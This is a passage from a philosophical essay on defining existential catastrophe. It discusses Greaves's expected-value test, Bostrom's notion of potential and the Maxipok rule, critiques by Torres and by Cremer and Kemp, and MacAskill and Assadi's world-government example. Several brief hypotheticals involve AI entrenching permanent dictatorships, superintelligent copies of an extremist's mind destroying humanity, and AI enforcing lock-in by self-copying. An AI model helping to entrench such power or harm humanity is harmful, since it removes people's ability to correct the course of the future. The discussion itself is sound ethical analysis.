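The same distinction arises in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. You can take a closed box alone, or take it along with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that it contains the million, but doesn't cause the money to be there. Conditioning therefore favours taking one box, whereas imaging favours taking both. Philosophers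 disagree about which choice is right, and those who favour taking one box may be less attracted to imaging here.

Greaves thinks it makes little practical difference whether the discovery counts as a catastrophe. Even if it did, it wouldn't follow that people should spend money on preventing the discovery, because they plausibly couldn't make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. She just prefers to be able to say that the discovery is evidence of a catastrophe without being one.

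### The formula

With imaging, Greaves's test for whether an event C is an existential catastrophe is:

E[V, p] − E[V, p<sub>C</sub>] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p<sub>X</sub>])

- V is the value of each way the world might turn out.
- p is the set of evidential probabilities for a particular evaluator at a particular time.
- E[V, p] is the expected value of the world, calculated with those probabilities.
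- X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity.
- p<sub>C</sub> and p<sub>X</sub> are the probabilities after imaging on C and on X.
- α is the threshold for "a large fraction", such as 0.9 or 0.5.

C is an existential catastrophe if it would destroy more than a fraction α of the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy. In the original example, the takeover reduces expected value by 80 − 4 = 76, and extinction would reduce it by 80. With α at 0.9, the threshold is 72, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe.

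Comparing events with extinction excludes value that doesn't depend on humanity. Suppose happy aliens elsewhere have lives worth 1,000. The takeover lowers the total from 1,080 to 1,004, a loss of only 7 per cent. But extinction would lower it to 1,000, so the takeover destroys 76 of the 80 units that depend on humanity. The comparison also avoids having to decide what counts as zero value.

Greaves acknowledges that the formula assumes extinction would be very bad. If humanity's future had an expected value of −10, extinction would be an improvement and the right-hand side would be negative. An event that changed nothing would then satisfy the formula.

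A less obvious difficulty is that the verdict depends on how one describes the event. Suppose that before the takeover in Secret lock-in, expected value was 80 and, on the evidence, any such regime would have a 20 per cent chance of being permanent. Imaging on "a regime takes over" gives 48, a loss of 40 per cent, which is too small to qualify even with α at 0.5. Imaging on "a regime takes over and AI makes it permanent" gives zero. Both descriptions are true of the same takeover. Greaves uses the fuller one, which gives the intuitive answer, but people living under the regime wouldn't know that this description was true.

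Objective chances would avoid this problem, because the chance of escape dropped to almost nothing at the takeover, whatever people knew. But they can't be the chances of fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future has always had a probability of 1 and no event ever changes expected value. Greaves considers using the chances from higher-level descriptions of the world, in which a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. President Kennedy was using something like these chances when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even". But there are many such levels, including biology, psychology and the social sciences, and it isn't clear which one to use.

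Objective chances also make it easier to talk about the past. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known since. By 2023 the evidence already includes the takeover, so imaging on it doesn't change the evidential probabilities, and a definition that uses them seems to imply that the takeover wasn't a catastrophe. The obvious solution is to use the probabilities from before it happened. Greaves compares the difficulty to a problem in the philosophy of science, where a fact that scientists already know for certain seems unable to support a new theory. She expects that whatever solves that problem will solve this one. On balance she prefers evidential probabilities, but says that readers who worry more about past catastrophes might reasonably prefer chances.

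### What "permanent" adds

The formula does not specify how long a loss must last. Greaves's preferred definition therefore requires the loss of expected value to be permanent as well as large. Replacing expected value with actual value gives an *ex post* version, which she accepts as an alternative, although under it helping a stranger across the road could count as a catastrophe if it happened to lead to such a loss.

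Trying to avoid that result by counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, such as the deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami, would exclude the events that the term is for, because a takeover or a population collapse does most of its harm over the whole of the future.

Greaves adds "permanent" to exclude the case in which a sadist briefly tortures an astronomical number of people. She does so partly because the case is unrealistic. The disasters people actually worry about would make the whole future worse, and a narrower term keeps attention on them. But if a short disaster on this scale ever became a real possibility, her definition would exclude it even though it would be as bad as extinction.

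The sadist's damage is temporary only in a particular sense. Suppose that the future was worth 80 and the victims' suffering amounts to −80, so that expected value falls to zero. It will always be true that the sadist destroyed all the expected value the future had at the time, and in that sense every loss is permanent. Greaves uses a different sense, which she explains in a note. A loss is permanent only if, whichever date one chooses, a large fraction of the value that lies ahead from then on is missing. From 2201 onwards nothing is missing, so the sadist's crime doesn't qualify.

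A regime that people might escape still qualifies if one calculates the expected value of the future using the probabilities that held at the takeover, because at least 95 per cent of that value is then missing from every date onward. Greaves doesn't say whether to keep those probabilities or update them as history unfolds. Updating them would revive the puzzle about a regime that falls. But imaging starts from the probabilities at a single time, and she wants a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown to count, so her definition works only if the probabilities stay fixed.

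That 1 per cent has to be the chance that people will *ever* escape. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling in each century would last 10,000 years on average, and would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving for 50,000. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and people recover fully, almost none of the future's value would be lost. The regime's takeover would then not be an existential catastrophe, even though hundreds of generations could live and die under it.

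## What "potential" assumes about a good future

Every calculation so far has used an invented figure for the value of a flourishing future, usually 100. The definitions work with any figure, but someone has to decide which futures deserve a high one. Bostrom suggests an answer in his papers, and much of the criticism of his definition is directed at that answer.

### Posthumanity and technological maturity

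In 2002, Bostrom treated posthumanity as the goal, a stage at which people would have much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives. In one of the "crunches" he describes, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement takes over the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to keep people from ever reaching posthumanity.

By this standard, as Bostrom points out, failing to develop technology is an existential disaster. He uses this to answer the complaint that technology creates most of the risk. Without technology, he argues, people would have no chance of avoiding existential risks. But this is true by definition, so it won't persuade anyone who doesn't share the goal of becoming posthuman. A stronger argument is that people without rockets can't deflect an asteroid, whether or not they share that goal.

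By 2013, Bostrom had replaced posthumanity with technological maturity and sorted existential risks into four new classes.

| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches it, because civilization collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches it, but in a dismal way that nobody can put right |
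| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them permanently |

Technological maturity is a broader goal than Bostrom's earlier one, posthumanity, because a society could master nearly every feasible technology and still leave human bodies as they are. Bostrom justified the new goal by arguing that a mature civilization could use its powers to create things of great value, such as vast numbers of long and fulfilling lives. But his definitions of all four classes of existential risk still depend on technological maturity.

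Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, objects that there are no "facts of the matter" to settle disputes about what potential is. A transhumanist, who wants people to use technology to overcome their biological limits, might measure it by growth in knowledge, wealth and population. An anarcho-primitivist might hold that life will reach its full potential only when people return to hunting and gathering. Others would measure progress by happiness instead of economic output, as Bhutan does.

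Disagreement doesn't prove there is no right answer. But anyone who has to classify a future needs an answer they can defend to other people, and the 2002 definition doesn't supply one. If people lived by foraging for the next billion years, in good health and at peace, Bostrom would class this as permanent stagnation, while the primitivist would call it a success.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that Bostrom's view of the future belongs to a small and unrepresentative group. They call it the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to belief in transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Under total utilitarianism, the goal is the greatest possible sum of well-being, so each extra happy life counts as a gain. Strong longtermism is the view that in some situations people ought to choose whatever they expect to be best for the far future.

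Their most telling example is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition puts this in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. That alone doesn't make the two equally bad, but Maxipok treats them as if they were, because it considers only the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Given a choice between a 10 per cent chance of extinction and an 11 per cent chance of this future, following Maxipok would mean choosing the chance of extinction.

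The evidence that few people share these beliefs is thinner. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. The second survey only shows who joined the association, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people in general would accept transhumanist ideas. They also accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they worry that a small, powerful group might decide which risks everyone else should run.

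### Keeping options open

Bostrom's best reply appeals to moral uncertainty. In 2013 he wrote that people may be confused about what is valuable and may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. He concluded that they should preserve, and if possible improve, their ability to recognize what is valuable and steer towards it. On this view, technological maturity matters because it gives later generations more options. A technologically mature society could return to foraging, but foragers whose ancestors had used up the easily reached coal and metals might be unable to settle other planets.

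Ord similarly proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", by reducing existential risk to a very low level, and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't tell what threatens their potential until they know what that potential is. Nobody wants to keep every option open, including permanent dictatorship, so someone has to decide in advance which options are worth keeping.

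This objection is weaker for some dangers than for others. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an asteroid strike might rule out many plausibly good futures, and that almost nobody would want to live in a nuclear winter. People don't need a complete theory of value to prevent those. The objection is stronger when a measure against one danger makes another more likely. Bostrom has argued that extreme surveillance might be needed to stop small groups from using weapons that could destroy civilization. Someone who fears permanent dictatorship more than those weapons will think that such surveillance closes off more options than it protects.

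The argument from open options isn't neutral about technology either. The primitivist could reply that a society pursuing technological maturity would destroy wild places and ways of life that no later generation could bring back. Moral uncertainty is a good reason to avoid irreversible steps, but it doesn't show that we should avoid steps away from advanced technology rather than steps toward it.

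Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's wording to Ord's in one respect. Bostrom states his goal openly, so readers can reject it, while a more abstract definition can hide the same values. They want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of different kinds of society. They suggest that the ethical work might begin with dystopias that most theories of value would reject. These would include a brutal permanent dictatorship, but probably not the contented plateau.

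### Successors, good and bad

People who agree about what a good future contains may still disagree about who has to be in it. Torres illustrates this with two imaginary extinctions.

In the first, humans evolve over millions of years into a new species that is wiser, fitter and more altruistic. This is a catastrophe only under a definition that requires *Homo sapiens* to survive, which Bostrom's does not. Cremer and Kemp would still rather study *Homo sapiens*, partly because researchers can ask living humans what future they want. Natural selection is too slow for this choice to matter to an assessment of the next century's risks, but deliberate enhancement might be fast enough.

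The other case is a problem for Bostrom's definition. Someone uploads a religious extremist's mind to a supercomputer, where it makes many copies of itself. The copies find ways to become far more intelligent than any human but keep the extremist's beliefs. They destroy humanity, settle the cosmos and live happily from then on. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and, by the transhumanist's measures, fulfilled its potential. Under the 2002 definition this is not an existential catastrophe, though Torres notes that Bostrom clearly wants such an event to count.

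Because the 2013 definition includes the word "desirable", Bostrom can answer Torres by denying that this future is desirable. But Torres has stipulated that the copies are happy, so a total utilitarian who counts their happiness might find it very desirable.

Greaves recommends replacing "potential" with expected value, but the answer still depends on which futures one considers good. Suppose that humanity's future had an expected value of 80 before the massacre. Someone who values happy minds of any kind might rate the successors' future at 90, so expected value has risen. Someone who values only a future shaped by humans or their chosen heirs might rate it at zero, so everything has been lost. They can reach these opposite conclusions even if they agree about every probability.

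Torres tentatively suggests defining the victims as "either our current population or any future population that we care about". This gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but only because it lets "we" decide whose future matters. Transhumanists and primitivists care about different future populations, and a group that cared only about its own descendants could use the same wording.

In 2013, Bostrom began to count even extinctions that might be for the best as existential risks. Anyone who follows the Maxipok rule therefore now has to try to prevent every premature extinction, including those a pessimist would welcome.

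### Maxipok and the world government

Bostrom distinguished Maxipok from a more cautious rule called maximin, which is to choose the action with the best worst case. Some risk of sudden destruction always remains, so the worst case for any action is that everyone is about to die. Bostrom remarks that under maximin, everyone should therefore start partying as if there were no tomorrow. Maxipok avoids this conclusion because it takes into account the probability of disaster.

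But the rule does not account for how good the future will be if there is no disaster, as MacAskill and Assadi argued in *Beyond Existential Risk* in January 2026. They imagine that terrorists have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. If governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction this century falls from 1 per cent to zero. The new government also reduces cultural and moral diversity and makes authoritarian control permanent, which lowers the value of civilization by 5 per cent at every future time.

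| | No world government | World government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 99% | 100% |
| Value of the future if people survive | 100 | 95 |
| Expected value | 99 | 95 |

Maxipok recommends the world government because it removes a risk of extinction, but expected value is 4 units higher without it. MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any action into two parts:

(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>) × K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub> × (K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

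Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript x marks the action, and b marks a baseline in which one does nothing useful. The first term is what the action gains by making catastrophe less likely, and the second is what it gains by improving the future if there is no catastrophe. For the world government, the sum is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4. If the risk of extinction had been above 5 per cent, the government would have been worth having.

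The example depends on the loss being small and certain. If the world government instead had a 5 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worth nothing, and otherwise did no harm, the expected value would still be 95. But the government would now raise existential risk from 1 per cent to 5, so Maxipok would rule it out. The rule goes wrong only when a future can be somewhat worse without being ruined.

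### Are most futures very good or very bad?

MacAskill and Assadi argue that Maxipok needs an assumption they call Dichotomy, which holds that nearly all possible futures are either very good or worth close to nothing, whatever people do. They trace the idea to a 2013 email from Bostrom replying to Beckstead's *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013).

Beckstead argued that the enormous size of the future is a reason to care about anything that permanently changes its course. Preventing extinction is one such "trajectory change", and a lasting improvement in political institutions is another. Extinction would be far worse than slightly flawed institutions, but that alone doesn't show that preventing extinction is the best use of someone's effort.

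Bostrom replied that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until it becomes "maximize expected good" and achieves "perfect sterility". He added that existential risk already includes becoming permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state. But he conceded that if plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are, the concept will be "a less useful tool for thinking about our choices". He said global values and coordination might vary in this way.

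In the same email, Bostrom mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible course over time. If so, a civilization that achieved 1 per cent of the possible value might be bound to reach 90 per cent eventually. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Once very rich people had everything they wanted for themselves, they might spend most of their resources on their ideals, but those ideals could be mistaken, such as building endless temples to a favourite god.

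Dichotomy might also hold if there were a limit to how good a future can be. Imagine a future with a hundred billion people who are free and wonderfully happy, with very little suffering. Few people would give it up for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better, which suggests that it is already close to the limit. But suffering doesn't seem to have such a limit, since a hell ten times as large is plausibly ten times as bad. Bad futures would then range from slightly bad to unimaginably bad, instead of clustering near zero. About 10<sup>22</sup> star systems are within reach, and even a minute chance of a hell on that scale could make extinction preferable, so this argument doesn't help to defend Maxipok.

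A third possibility is that the best use of resources is more than a thousand times better than nearly all the others that future people are likely to choose. Any civilization that didn't aim for it would then achieve almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi take no position on this, but argue that it wouldn't establish Dichotomy, because different groups may control different parts of space. If the groups that use resources well control 60 per cent of them, and the rest produce nothing of value, the future is worth 60. Raising their share to 61 per cent adds one unit, as much as the world government gained by removing the risk of extinction. But a future worth 60 instead of 100 isn't an existential catastrophe, even at a threshold of 50 per cent.

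This seems to be the strongest argument in the paper, because it applies even if people agree about what is best. It does require the division to last, which MacAskill and Assadi think is possible because star systems may be easier to defend than to conquer, and because advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against the original. They think some kind of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. If they are wrong, and the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, Maxipok would still have to be narrowed to a rule about keeping civilization alive, because Bostrom's clause about potential would cover nothing besides extinction.

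### A rule of thumb

Owen Cotton-Barratt, co-author of the 2015 definition, replied in a forum discussion of the paper (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He calls it a "type error" to describe Maxipok as false, because a rule of thumb should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. MacAskill and Assadi had tested a stricter claim, that in the highest-stakes decisions any action close to the best overall must also do nearly as much as possible to reduce existential risk. Cotton-Barratt doubts that Bostrom would have accepted that claim or the strong form of Dichotomy it requires.

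Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker version more plausible, in which most lock-ins with predictable, harmful effects on the long-term future would leave it less than 10 per cent as good as it would otherwise have been. These would count as existential catastrophes even if the threshold were a 90 per cent loss of value, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. The world government, which reduces the future's value by only 5 per cent, would be an unusual case.

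Cotton-Barratt offers this as an intuition and grants that "most" leaves room for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilization that uses its share well and one that doesn't. Nobody has counted the possible lock-ins, and it isn't obvious how anyone could. Cotton-Barratt's earlier post, *Beyond Maxipok*, treats avoiding existential risk as necessary but not sufficient for a great future. It proposes also aiming to put the world in a position to begin a good process of reflection, without yet committing to a particular version of that process.

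Before abandoning Maxipok, Cotton-Barratt would want proof that better actions exist and practical guidance for finding them. MacAskill and Assadi suggest some, such as requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically and temporarily banning claims to resources in space. They don't show that people who pursued such aims would usually do better than people who followed Maxipok. However, a rule of thumb is for cases where the expected value is too hard to work out. The world-government example gives the figures, so we can compare 95 with 99 directly.
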